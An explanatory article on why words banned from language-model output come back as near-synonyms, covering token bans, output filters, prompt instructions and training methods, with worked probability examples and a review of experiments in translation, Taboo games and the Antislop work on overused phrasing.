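# Why Banned Words Come Back as Near-Synonyms in Language Models, and Why Blocklists Lag Behind

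## What word blocklists are and what counts as drift

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that a language model, or the software around it, must not produce or accept. Developers use blocklists to block swear words, competitors' names, forbidden subjects and expressions that a model repeats too often. A model can replace a blocked word with a related one. OpenAI's help pages give the example of a recipe generator for a cook who has no pot. If the developer bans the word "pot", the recipe may mention a "saucepan" instead.

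Adjacent-vocabulary drift is the appearance of near-synonyms, related words or equivalent phrasings in place of listed ones, whatever the reason. The ban may have pushed the model towards "saucepan", or the word may have been in the recipes all along.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word; in English, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, it can be as short as one character and as long as one word. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

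$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities or picks the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a guide to one of OpenAI's early models, includes a real distribution of this kind. The most likely token is " Paris", with a leading space, at 41%. The second is "par" at 13%, presumably the start of a lower-case "paris", and " France", " The" and " fr" have 1% each.

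A developer can add a number, the logit bias, to any token's logit just before the draw. According to OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a reference page for programmers, a bias of −1 lowers a token's chances, while −100 should ban it. Adding b to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^b. With b = −1, " Paris" drops from 41% to about 20% and stays slightly ahead of "par". With b = −100, the factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which effectively removes the token. A token ban sets a token's probability to zero, or close to it, during generation. Since the probabilities must add up to one, other tokens take over the banned token's share.

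### Where a list can act

A token ban matches token numbers, not text. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a developer who wants to keep "time" from following "Once upon a" has to ban two tokens, one for the bare word and one for the same letters after a space. With both banned, the model continued with "midnight dreary", as in Poe's "The Raven", which is not a synonym. A ban can also block too much, because many words share a token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. The tool presented in the paper waits until the whole expression has appeared, then backtracks and lowers its probability. With a token ban, the developer sends the list of banned tokens with each request, so the list can change between requests.

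String matching works on text that the model has already written. Microsoft lets customers of its AI platform keep lists of up to 10,000 terms, each an exact string or a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many strings. A new term takes around five minutes to take effect, and an answer stops where it matches a listed term. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a similar service on Amazon's cloud, which allows only exact matches and phrases of up to three words. Customers edit their own entries, and Amazon continually updates a ready-made list of profanities.

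Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, distinguishes an outer regulator, which filters finished text, from an inner regulator, which constrains the generation itself. Outer filters of this sort match the written form of a text, not its meaning, so they err in both directions. One of Veale's examples is WordFilter, a small program for Twitter bots that rejects any text containing a listed string, even inside a longer word. It therefore blocks "Scunthorpe" and "homology" but passes a vulgar insult against an ethnic group if the vulgar word is not on the list. An outer filter also does not change the model's probabilities, so it can let a synonym through but cannot make one more likely to appear, unless the system generates again after each rejection.

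Developers can also put the list into the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's conversation (OpenAI also calls this the developer prompt). The model processes the instruction like any other text, without a program comparing characters, and what the instruction covers depends on how training has shaped the model's response to it. The developer can rewrite the instruction at any time. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions not to mention a concept reduced explicit mentions from a background rate of about 10% to zero. The text still shifted measurably towards the concept, but much less than when the prompt mentioned it directly.

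A list can also act earlier, during training. Developers may remove texts with listed words from the training data, or penalise the model for producing them. Paech and colleagues do the latter with pairs of right and wrong continuations. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, training marks "Elara" as wrong and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as right. This approach still matches strings or tokens, but it changes the model's weights, and its effects may spread beyond the listed items. Only whoever trains the model can make this change, and a correction has to wait for more training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, so it had to use an instruction in the developer prompt as a patch.

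Some lists apply to what users type. On Microsoft's platform, a prompt that matches a listed term returns an error message instead of an answer. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, requires providers to screen training data and user input, using keywords among other methods. A reference appendix calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week; models that run on a user's own device receive updates when the device is online. With input filters, a person finds the new wording, as in Veale's example of the spammer's "v1agra".

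Of these routes, only retraining is slow. But the five minutes at Microsoft start only when a customer adds the term, and someone has to think of it first. In a reactive update, someone adds an unwanted word to a list after seeing it in use, and most of the delay can be the time it takes to notice the word.

### How far the new word lies from the listed one

The smallest drift is to another form of the same word. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) forbade certain words in translations from English into Czech, a language with many word endings. They usually gave the forbidden word in its dictionary form, so the system could still produce it with a different ending. Training on stems instead of full forms reduced the problem, but it persisted in many cases.

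Stemming doesn't connect a banned word to its near-synonyms. Jon and colleagues give the example "He dodged the ball", which should become "He avoided the ball" under a ban on "dodge". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Taboo, the party game in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious words for it. In one version they blocked every token that shared a stem with a forbidden word, and they note that this leaves the model with synonyms or roundabout descriptions.

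A substitute may also be a word from the same category that isn't a synonym. "Freya" can replace "Elara" as the name of a princess, for example, and the training pairs of Paech and colleagues rely on such substitutions.

The widest gap is between different constructions with the same function. The lists in *Antislop* include the sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y", which a regular expression can catch. "Less an X than a Y" draws the same contrast but shares almost no words with that pattern, so adding spellings and endings to the list won't catch it. Whether the new expression is a substitute at all also becomes a matter of judgement. Few people would dispute that "avoided" stands in for "dodged", but sometimes a sentence simply needs a contrast.

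### When a substitute counts as failure

OpenAI's comment on the saucepan is "Perfect!" Some people use blocklists specifically to get substitutes. Jon and colleagues paraphrase a sentence by translating it several times, each time forbidding some of the words from the previous round. *ParaBank* (2019), a large collection of paraphrases, was made by translating under the same kind of constraints, which can require words as well as forbid them.

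Drift is a failure only if the blocklist was meant to stop a habit, a meaning or a topic, rather than one particular word. A firm that must keep a competitor's name out of print for legal reasons has what it wants when the model writes "another supplier" instead. The same substitution means the ban has failed if the firm wanted the model not to mention competitors at all.

Drift is harder to judge for verbal tics, which are expressions that a model repeats largely regardless of whether they fit the context. Paech and colleagues found that the name "Elara" appears 85,513 times as often in creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. If the model replaces "Elara" with a dozen other names, the tic is gone, but if it settles on one name, that name becomes the new tic.

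The right measure depends on the blocklist's aim. The suppression rate is the percentage fall in the frequency of the listed items. Paech and colleagues use it to measure how well their methods work, and it would be enough for the firm with the legal problem, but it doesn't cover unlisted words. If the target is a habit, a meaning or a topic, the measure to use is the class share, which is the frequency of all the words that serve the unwanted purpose, listed or not. Class share takes more work to measure because someone must first decide which words belong to the group.

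### Three explanations and the test between them

Displacement is drift that the ban causes, so the new word would be rarer without the ban. With a common cause, listed and unlisted words are both frequent because training favoured what they share. For instance, OpenAI found a single training reward that tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". In late discovery, the unlisted word was already frequent, but people noticed it only after listing the first one.

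Testing whether a ban makes a model replace listed words with unlisted ones requires counting both kinds of words, with and without the ban, on the same model and prompts. Some invented figures for the recipe generator illustrate this comparison.

| Mentions per 1,000 recipes | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "pot" | 300 | 0 |
| "saucepan", if the ban displaces | 20 | 250 |
| "saucepan", if it does not | 250 | 250 |

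The suppression rate is 100% in both cases. If the ban causes displacement, it accounts for 230 of the 250 saucepan mentions, and the class share falls only from 320 to 250. If it doesn't, all 250 mentions would have appeared without the ban, and the class share falls from 550 to 250. Mixed results are also possible. If saucepan mentions rose from 150 to 250, the ban would be responsible for 100 of them, and the other 150 would have some other explanation. A developer who looks only at recipes written under the ban sees only the right-hand column, which is identical in both cases.

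The model and the prompts need to stay fixed because changing either can alter the counts even without a ban. If a company compares last year's model without the list to this year's model with it, any difference in the counts could come from either the new model or the list.

Candussio and colleagues come close to the required design. They gave the same models the same 194 Italian Taboo cards with no ban, with a ban in the prompt, and with the forbidden stems blocked during generation. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, avoided the forbidden words and words with the same root on 34.0% of the cards without a ban, 91.2% with the prompt, and 98.5% with the stems blocked. But the researchers counted only those words and the target word itself where a description gave it away. They did not count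 substitutes, so their results can fill only the "pot" row of such a table, not the "saucepan" rows.

Common cause and late discovery produce the same pattern of counts. Both can be true of one word, since common cause is about why the word is frequent and late discovery is about when people noticed it. Testing for late discovery requires output from before the listing. If the unlisted word was already common then, the list cannot have caused it. Testing for common cause requires finding a reward or body of data in training that favours both the listed and unlisted words, removing it, and seeing whether both decline.

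## What theory predicts: where the probability goes and why lists lag

A token ban prevents the model from choosing a word but doesn't change its scores for the other words. This makes it easy to calculate where the banned word's probability goes, at least for a single choice.

### What a ban does to one choice

Let B be the set of banned tokens and p(B) their total probability at some point in the text. The software sets these tokens to zero and divides every other probability by what is left. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, gives the formula for the new distribution q, here in slightly simpler notation:

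$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(B)} \quad \text{if } x \notin B, \qquad q(x) = 0 \quad \text{if } x \in B$$

The probability of every remaining word is divided by the same number, so the ratios between these words don't change. A word that was five times as likely as another still is. The most likely alternatives therefore gain the most probability in absolute terms.

This distribution is the closest to the original among all those that avoid the banned tokens, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lee presents it as an improvement on setting the banned logits to minus infinity, but the paper's formulas for the two methods describe the same distribution.

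Now suppose a developer wants to get rid of a whole class of words, C, and has listed only the part B. The class share at this point in the text becomes

$$\frac{p(C) - p(B)}{1 - p(B)}$$

In an invented example, a model is explaining why a program crashes and has just written "there's a little". The developer dislikes creature metaphors but would be happy with "bug" in its usual sense of a programming error.

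| Next word | No ban | "goblin" banned | "gremlin" banned too | "imp" banned too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goblin" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "gremlin" | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| "imp" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 |
| "bug" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| other words | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Creature words together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |

Banning "goblin" gives a suppression rate of 100%, but the class share falls only from 0.70 to 0.50. Half of the probability of "goblin" moves to "gremlin" and "imp", which are in the same class, and the other half moves to "bug" and the other words outside the class.

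This calculation uses only each word's original probability, not its meaning. "Bug" gains four times as much as "imp" because it was four times as likely. Near-synonyms gain a lot of probability after a ban because they tend to fit the same contexts as the banned word, so the model already gave them a high probability there.

Banning a token can't raise the class share at a single choice, but it lowers that share least when the share is already high. If creature words had a share of 0.95 instead of 0.70, with "goblin" still at 0.40, banning "goblin" would lower their share only to 0.92.

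The example also shows how displacement and late discovery can both contribute to how often one word appears. The first ban raises the probability of "gremlin" from 0.25 to 0.42, so it accounts for 40% of the gremlins that appear afterward. This percentage always equals the banned word's original probability at that point in the text, so where "goblin" had a probability of 1%, the ban would account for only 1% of the gremlins. If gremlins turn up mostly in places where the model was unlikely to write "goblin", then banning "goblin" can't explain many of them.

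This all assumes that the software draws words at random. If it always picks the most likely word instead, the model writes "goblin" every time before the ban and "gremlin" every time after it, so the class share stays at 100%. Once "gremlin" is also banned, "bug" becomes the most likely word and the class share drops to zero. Depending on a sampling setting, the same two entries can therefore lower the class share gradually or have no effect on it until the second is added.

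### When a banned expression spans several tokens

Many words and almost all phrases consist of more than one token. The software may then block only the token that would complete the banned expression, after the model has already written the beginning. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, illustrate the consequence with a model that writes two letters, each A or B, with AA, AB, BA and BB equally likely. If AA is forbidden, the other three would each get a third if the software discarded every finished text containing AA and started again.

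Blocking at each step gives a different result. The model still starts with A half the time and then has to continue with B, so AB's probability is one half, while BA and BB stay at a quarter each. AB's probability would still be one half even if the model had originally followed an A with a B only one time in 10,000.

The gap grows with the length of the text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 permitted strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the model. Only one of them, 00000, starts with a zero. It should come up once in 17 times, but step-by-step blocking produces it half the time.

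In these cases the probability goes to texts with the same beginning, whatever they mean. Suppose a model built "goblin" from "gob" and "lin", and the software blocked "lin" after "gob". The probability would probably go to words such as "goblet", and "gremlin" would gain nothing because the model has already written "gob". The backtracking tool of Paech and colleagues returns to the first token of the expression, where the model can still choose "gremlin".

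Melcer and colleagues also tested this on real text. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model, to carry out five writing tasks without using a particular vowel. With step-by-step blocking, instructions for tying a tie without the letter I used "necktube" for "necktie" and "unches" for "inches". The outputs followed the rule but often missed its point. Human raters scored how well the outputs kept to the rule's intent on a scale from 1 to 3, and step-by-step blocking averaged 2.32. The researchers' own method, which goes back some way after an error and chooses again, averaged 2.84. Only four people did the rating, with 25 texts each.

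Extending a list can make the distortion worse if the new entries are close neighbours of the old ones. In a simulation by the same researchers, a model wrote three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. Banning AAA and CCC produced a KL divergence of 0.0155 from an even spread over the permitted strings. Banning AAA and AAC raised it to 0.0429. With that second pair banned, every string that starts with AA has to end in B, so AAB comes up one time in nine instead of the one in 25 expected from an even spread.

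According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the exact correction is to weight each candidate token by the probability that a text continuing from it ends up acceptable. The model doesn't supply that probability, and estimating it by trial and error takes a lot of computation. In the vowel experiment, a method that preserves the original proportions averaged 321 model calls per output token and often reached the limit of 2,000 calls after a word or two.

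### Why prompts and training follow different rules

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes blocking tokens from prompting and training, which change the probabilities a model assigns. Blocking leaves those probabilities as they were but removes some continuations, which guarantees that certain text can't come out.

When the prompt includes an instruction such as "don't mention goblins", the model computes a new distribution, and no general formula links it to the old one. If training has taught the model to interpret such requests broadly, the instruction might lower the probability of "gremlin" along with "goblin", and the class share could fall well below the 0.50 that the ban achieves. The instruction might instead leave the probability of "gremlin" unchanged, or make creatures more likely by mentioning them. Only experiments can show which of these happens, and the result may differ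 between models.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. When an update penalises a token, it raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. In the invented example, "gremlin" is five times as likely as "imp", so a penalty on "goblin" raises the logit of "gremlin" five times as much. Training therefore increases the most likely substitute's lead over the others. A token ban changes neither logit, so "gremlin" stays five times as likely as "imp".

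When a less likely word is penalised, the biggest gain goes to the word that was already most likely, so penalising "imp" would mainly strengthen "goblin". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised output was less likely. If a developer trains against rare additions to a list without continuing to penalise the common words, the common words could come back. This is an extrapolation. Peng and colleagues tested their analysis on mathematics problems, and in a real network an update for one context also changes the probabilities in others.

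Training can even push probability towards words with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

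This can happen because DPO only has to widen the gap between the two answers, so both may fall. Where the probability goes depends on how the model computes logits. It stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and compares it with another vector that represents the text so far. Training on the pair moves the text's vector along the difference between "No" and "Never". Most of what the two words have in common cancels out in that difference, presumably including their negative meaning. Tokens whose vectors point the same way as the remainder gain probability, whatever they mean.

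In a larger experiment, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem was worst for pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways, and a blocklist that pairs each unwanted word with a close substitute may well produce such pairs. Paech and colleagues try to prevent this by offering several alternatives at once and holding the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

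So the 0.50 in the table applies only to a token ban. With a prompt or training, the class share may be higher or lower, and the new word need not be a near-synonym.

### The reactive cycle

The calculations so far take the list as given. In practice, someone has to find out which words belong on it, and reactive lists grow in a cycle. A word spreads through the model's output until someone notices it. People count its uses to confirm that it has become more frequent, then look for the cause. They add it to the list, ship the change, and eventually notice the next word.

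OpenAI's account of the goblins contains most of these steps. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be added. The counts showed a rise, but it didn't look alarming, and OpenAI began searching for a cause only after another increase some months later. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI checked "frog" too and found that most of its uses were legitimate.

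As this case shows, looking for the cause can identify several words to list at once. A list that grows only through complaints tends to gain them one by one, and the delays add up. If each round takes eight weeks and adds one word, creature words in the table's model have a share of 0.70 for the first eight weeks, 0.50 for the next eight and 0.14 for the last eight, an average of about 0.45 over 24 weeks. If the developer had listed all three words at the end of the first round, the average would have been about 0.23.

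People probably notice the most frequent words first. Before the ban, "gremlin" is only the second most common creature, after "goblin". After the ban it is the most common, and it would be even if its probability had stayed at 0.25. We would therefore expect people to notice gremlins shortly after a ban on "goblin", whether or not displacement occurs.

### How much text it takes to detect a change

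Counting words is quick, but small changes in rare words take a lot of text to establish. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses and its rate doubles to 2. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives this formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n observations in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

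Here p̄ is the average of the two proportions. The first z depends on the significance level α, the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The second depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real change. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which give z-values of 1.960 and 0.842. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000 responses before the change and as many after it. These samples contain only about 24 responses with the word before the change and 47 after it.

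This sample size is for testing a single word that someone already suspects. A team that doesn't know which words to look for has to test the whole vocabulary, say 50,000 words. At a significance level of 5%, about 2,500 of them would set off a false alarm even if no rate had changed. The standard remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to one in a million. The first z then rises to about 4.89, and n to about 986,000.

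A developer whose product writes 5,000 responses a day would need 47 days of output on each side of the change to test the suspected word, and 197 days for the full screening. Stored logs can supply the earlier period, but the developer has to wait for the later one. Confirming a word already under suspicion, such as "goblin", therefore takes much less output than finding a near-synonym that nobody has thought of.

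The same formula gives quite different values for the options in between. The table below shows these values for 20 creature words, each with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, on the assumption that no response contains more than one of them.

| What the developer tests | Responses needed in each period |
|---|---|
| One suspected word, which doubles | 235,000 |
| Each of 20 suspected words separately | 448,000 |
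| Each of 50,000 words separately | 986,000 |
| The 20 words as one group, if all of them double | 12,000 |
| The 20 words as one group, if only one doubles | 3,200,000 |

If a common cause raises all the words, counting them as a group needs by far the least data of any test. A developer who suspects a common cause can list the likely related words and add up their counts to get an answer before each word stands out on its own. If only one of the 20 words has changed, though, the other 19 hide the change in the total.

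The real numbers are likely to be higher, because the formula treats responses as independent and words tend to cluster. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) finds that this clustering is generally stronger for rarer words. In a chat service, someone writing a fantasy novel may get goblins in one reply after another. With invented but modest values of ten responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same conversation, the 235,000 would grow to about 447,000.

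A provider with millions of responses a day has enough text for any of these tests. But many words really do change in frequency, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a news event or a new product. Researchers who study the influence of language models on academic writing face the same problem. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) uses a language model to sort words with changing frequencies in computer science abstracts into topic words, such as "blockchain", and style words, such as "delve". Setting aside the topic words removes many irrelevant changes, but someone still has to decide which style words are unwanted.

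The choice of measure also affects which words rank highest. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) divides a word's later frequency by its earlier one. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses both this kind of ratio and the difference from the expected frequency, and notes that large differences pick out common words and large ratios rare ones. A word that rises from 100 to 105 per 10,000 responses has a difference five times as large as that of "goblin" rising from 1 to 2. Sorting by difference therefore puts "goblin" far down the list, while sorting by ratio puts it among thousands of rare words whose counts have doubled by chance.

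### Why the suppression rate looks good while the habit persists

The obvious way to check whether a new entry worked is to count the listed words again and calculate the suppression rate. If the list contains only "goblin", that rate stays the same however often the model writes "gremlin", so it doesn't show whether the habit has gone. In the invented example, the suppression rate is 100% after each of the three bans, while the class share is 0.50 after the first, 0.14 after the second and zero after the third. A team that watches only the suppression rate can't tell an incomplete list from a complete one, so it has no reason to look for missing words until users report them, which starts the cycle again.

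Bans imposed through prompts or training can also look more effective than they are, because people tend to list a word when its frequency is near its peak, and some words would have declined anyway. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* counts a word as having risen and then fallen if its peak was at least 1.5 times its starting frequency and it ended at no more than 95% of the peak, without too many ups and downs. If a developer added such a word to a system prompt at its peak, a before-and-after comparison would show a positive suppression rate even if the instruction did nothing. Running the same prompts with and without the instruction avoids this error.

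The remedy is to define the class of words before the ban and count every word in it, using stored output for the pre-ban counts. A class defined after the ban tends to consist of the words people have already noticed.

### Where lists can work

A blocklist can work if B contains all of C, because the new class share is then zero, as in the last column of the goblin table. This is practical when the class is small and closed. A developer who doesn't want a model to name a day of the week can cover nearly all the cases by listing the seven names and their abbreviations, although "the day after tomorrow" would still get through. Creature words are an open class, so a list can't cover them all, because a model can always make up a new one.

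*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking invalid tokens can improve a model's answers, because it shifts probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. The same renormalisation raises the probability of "gremlin", but the constraints in this kind of work usually define what the model may write, such as anything that fits a certain data format, and exclude the rest. A blocklist permits every word that isn't on it, so any unwanted word that nobody has thought of gets a share of the freed probability. Where the acceptable answers can be listed, as in a form with fixed options, a list of permitted words avoids the problem.

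Other words have no close substitute. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A complete ban multiplies all the remaining probabilities by 100, which raises "Mural" to only 5%. The other 95% is spread over words that were even less likely, so the next word is hard to predict.

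*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the term feasible mass for the total probability that a model gives to permitted tokens, and shows that blocking distorts the output more when this mass is smaller. The feasible mass is 0.60 after the first ban in the goblin example and 0.01 in the tapestry example. To avoid cases like the tapestry, Paech and colleagues let the developer choose a weaker setting. One such setting divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, but "Mural" still has only about a twentieth of what is left, too little to count as a serious candidate. The model then writes "Tapestry" even though it is on the list, which is the right result in an essay on tapestries.

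The formula for the class share also works only for classes of single words at a single point in the text. After a ban on "goblin", "gremlin" and "imp", the model might write "a little green troublemaker". The word after "a little" would then be "green", which is among the "other words" in the table, so the class share of zero in the last column would be too low. A ban can also change what the model writes afterwards, including how many places there are where a creature would fit. For whole texts, the class share has to be counted from actual output.

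## Experiments that block words during generation or train them away

Most experiments on forbidden words count how often the listed words still appear, and very few count the words that replaced them. There is therefore little direct evidence about the class share, and much of the evidence on substitutes comes from examples, appendices and side results.

### Forbidden words in machine translation

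In 2023, Jon and colleagues worked with a translation model they had trained on 61 million English-Czech sentence pairs. The model was far smaller than today's chat models, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but their method of counting evasion is still useful.

The researchers compared three methods. A translation program keeps several unfinished versions of a sentence at once, and beam filtering discards any version that contains a forbidden word. A score penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logits of forbidden words. With learned constraints, the list of forbidden words follows the English sentence in the input, and the model learns from examples to avoid them. To make these examples, the researchers translated the training sentences with an earlier model and listed the words that it used but the human translator didn't.

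With the first two methods, blocking more words lowered translation quality. In the hardest test, the list contained nearly every content word of the model's own first translation. The strictest beam filter let only 9% of these words through, but BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, fell from 46.5 to 8.7. A milder setting kept BLEU at 45.1 but let 76% of the words through.

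In a second task, the list contained only words from the first translation that were missing from a human translation. Learned constraints got the highest BLEU scores, with a rise from 30.9 to 38.5 on a standard set of news texts. Ordinary users are unlikely to see such a gain, because the researchers made the list from the same human translation they used for scoring.

Jon and colleagues measured evasion by counting the forbidden words twice, first in the exact form on the list and then after reducing both the list and the translation to dictionary forms.

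| What the model saw in training | Forbidden words that came back in the exact form | In any form | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full word forms | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

After training on full forms, a quarter of the forbidden words came back with a different ending or in another form that the exact count missed. Training on stems narrowed the gap between the exact count and the count of all forms from 25 to 17 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a partial success, but the gap narrowed because more words came back unchanged, and slightly more forbidden words got through counting all forms. The count of all forms is a little imprecise because the software that finds dictionary forms sometimes gives two answers for the same word.

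One published example is a sentence about Michael Jackson's former bodyguard, who claimed that the singer had deliberately riled up the media. The forbidden words included the Czech "bodyguard", "média", "tvrdil" (claimed) and "rozzuřit" (enrage). The new translation used "osobní strážce" (personal guard) and "sdělovací prostředky" (another term for the media), but it also used "tvrdí", the present tense of "tvrdil", and still contained "rozzuřit". Counting dictionary forms catches "tvrdí" but neither of the two synonyms. Jon and colleagues had no reason to count those, because good synonyms were the goal of their tasks.

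Candussio and colleagues later tried to block inflected forms during generation in their experiments with Taboo cards. Their ban on stems covers every token that begins a forbidden stem or starts with one, so for the English word "dodge" it would also remove the token "do". Another version let the model finish each word, compared its stem with the list, and went back to the start of the word if they matched. This left permitted words available, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, still followed the rules on 96.4% of the cards, compared with 98.5% under the ban on stems.

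Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the word to be guessed, which wasn't on the list. The researchers also had a second model guess the words from the descriptions. The right word was among its ten most likely guesses 17.0% of the time when the descriptions were written with backtracking, compared with 11.3% when the ban was only in the prompt. The researchers suggest that blocking pushes the model writing the descriptions towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. If so, the blocked words' meaning mostly survived, though this evidence is indirect.

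Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the meaning of the forbidden words with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. For each word, they found the feature that responded most strongly and pushed the internal state away from it while the model wrote. Gemma kept to the rules on only 55.7% of the cards, up from 34.0% with no ban. Yet its descriptions were the easiest to guess of those compared here, at 21.1%. Steering away from a concept was therefore a poor replacement for blocking its words, and it didn't remove the concept either.

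### How Antislop builds its list

The most extensive experiments on verbal tics are in *Antislop*, in which Paech and colleagues call such overused expressions "slop". They don't compile the list by hand. For each model, they generate 2,000 texts from creative writing prompts posted on Reddit and compare the frequency f of every pattern p with its frequency in human writing:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

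Human frequencies for single words come from a general word-frequency database, and those for phrases come from Reddit stories and old books. Before counting phrases, the software removes common function words, so "voice barely whisper" stands for "voice barely above a whisper". In Gemma 3 12B, the ratio is 3,833 for "unsettlingly", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs". The patterns with the highest ratios go on the list. The settings for a 2,000-item list are 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases.

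An appendix compares the profiles of 67 models, and many of the most overused expressions are close variants of one another. "Flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" are each among the 120 most overused words in more than 90% of the models. "Voice barely whisper" is among the top 40 three-word phrases in 68.7% of them, and "voice barely audible" in 35.8%. The figures for "air thick scent" and "air thick smell" are 49.3% and 19.4%.

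These rankings come from profiling, not from testing a ban. If a developer banned the phrase about the scent and then noticed the one about the smell, the second phrase would look like a substitute, even though it was already one of the most overused phrases in about a fifth of the models. The appendix therefore makes late discovery a plausible explanation for at least some near-synonyms. It is also consistent with a common cause, but doesn't identify one.

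### Why long token bans fail and backtracking is slow

Paech and colleagues first tested the simplest remedy, a logit bias of −100 on the first token of every listed pattern. As the "catatonic" example showed, this also blocks other words that start with the same token. The problem is much worse for phrases, which make up half of the 2,000-item list. Blocking "voice barely above a whisper" this way means blocking "voice" in every sentence.

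The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate the resulting stories out of 100 for spelling, coherence, repetition and general quality. Gemma 3 12B scored 67.8 without a ban and 28 with 8,000 banned patterns, when its stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. The researchers consider token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns. So a long token ban has a high suppression rate partly because the model can no longer write normal English.

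Their own backtracking tool, the Antislop Sampler, avoids this because it reacts only to complete expressions. Before it draws again, it changes the probability of the expression's first token as follows:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The developer chooses the strength s, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a full ban). Before the sampler draws again, a min-p filter removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the sampler draws the same token again, it keeps the expression to avoid an endless loop.

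In the essay on tapestry weaving, s is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.1, so the filter removes "Mural" and leaves "Tapestry" as the only candidate. If the fraction stayed at 0.1, "Mural" would pass the filter once s reached about 0.23, and "Tapestry" would fail it once s rose above about 0.43. The outcome therefore depends on a fairly narrow range of settings, and the right setting depends on how strongly the context calls for the word.

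Paech and colleagues tested this trade-off by asking for stories that had to include a listed phrase three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them. At full strength, it removed every listed pattern, and the quality rating rose slightly. The sampler also works with regular expressions, and it eliminated the "not X, but Y" family of sentences in Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba.

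Backtracking slows generation. The sampler produced 69% less text per second with 1,000 patterns and 96% less with 8,000, so the same amount of text would take about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively, on the same hardware. The researchers describe these as worst cases, partly because their program generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. Still, each near-synonym a developer adds to the list causes more backtracking, which is a good reason to train the words away instead.

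### How FTPO trains words away

The training method in *Antislop* is called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler backtracks, it saves a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the listed expression, and several alternative tokens. Each alternative was probable enough under the model to pass the min-p filter and doesn't start another listed expression.

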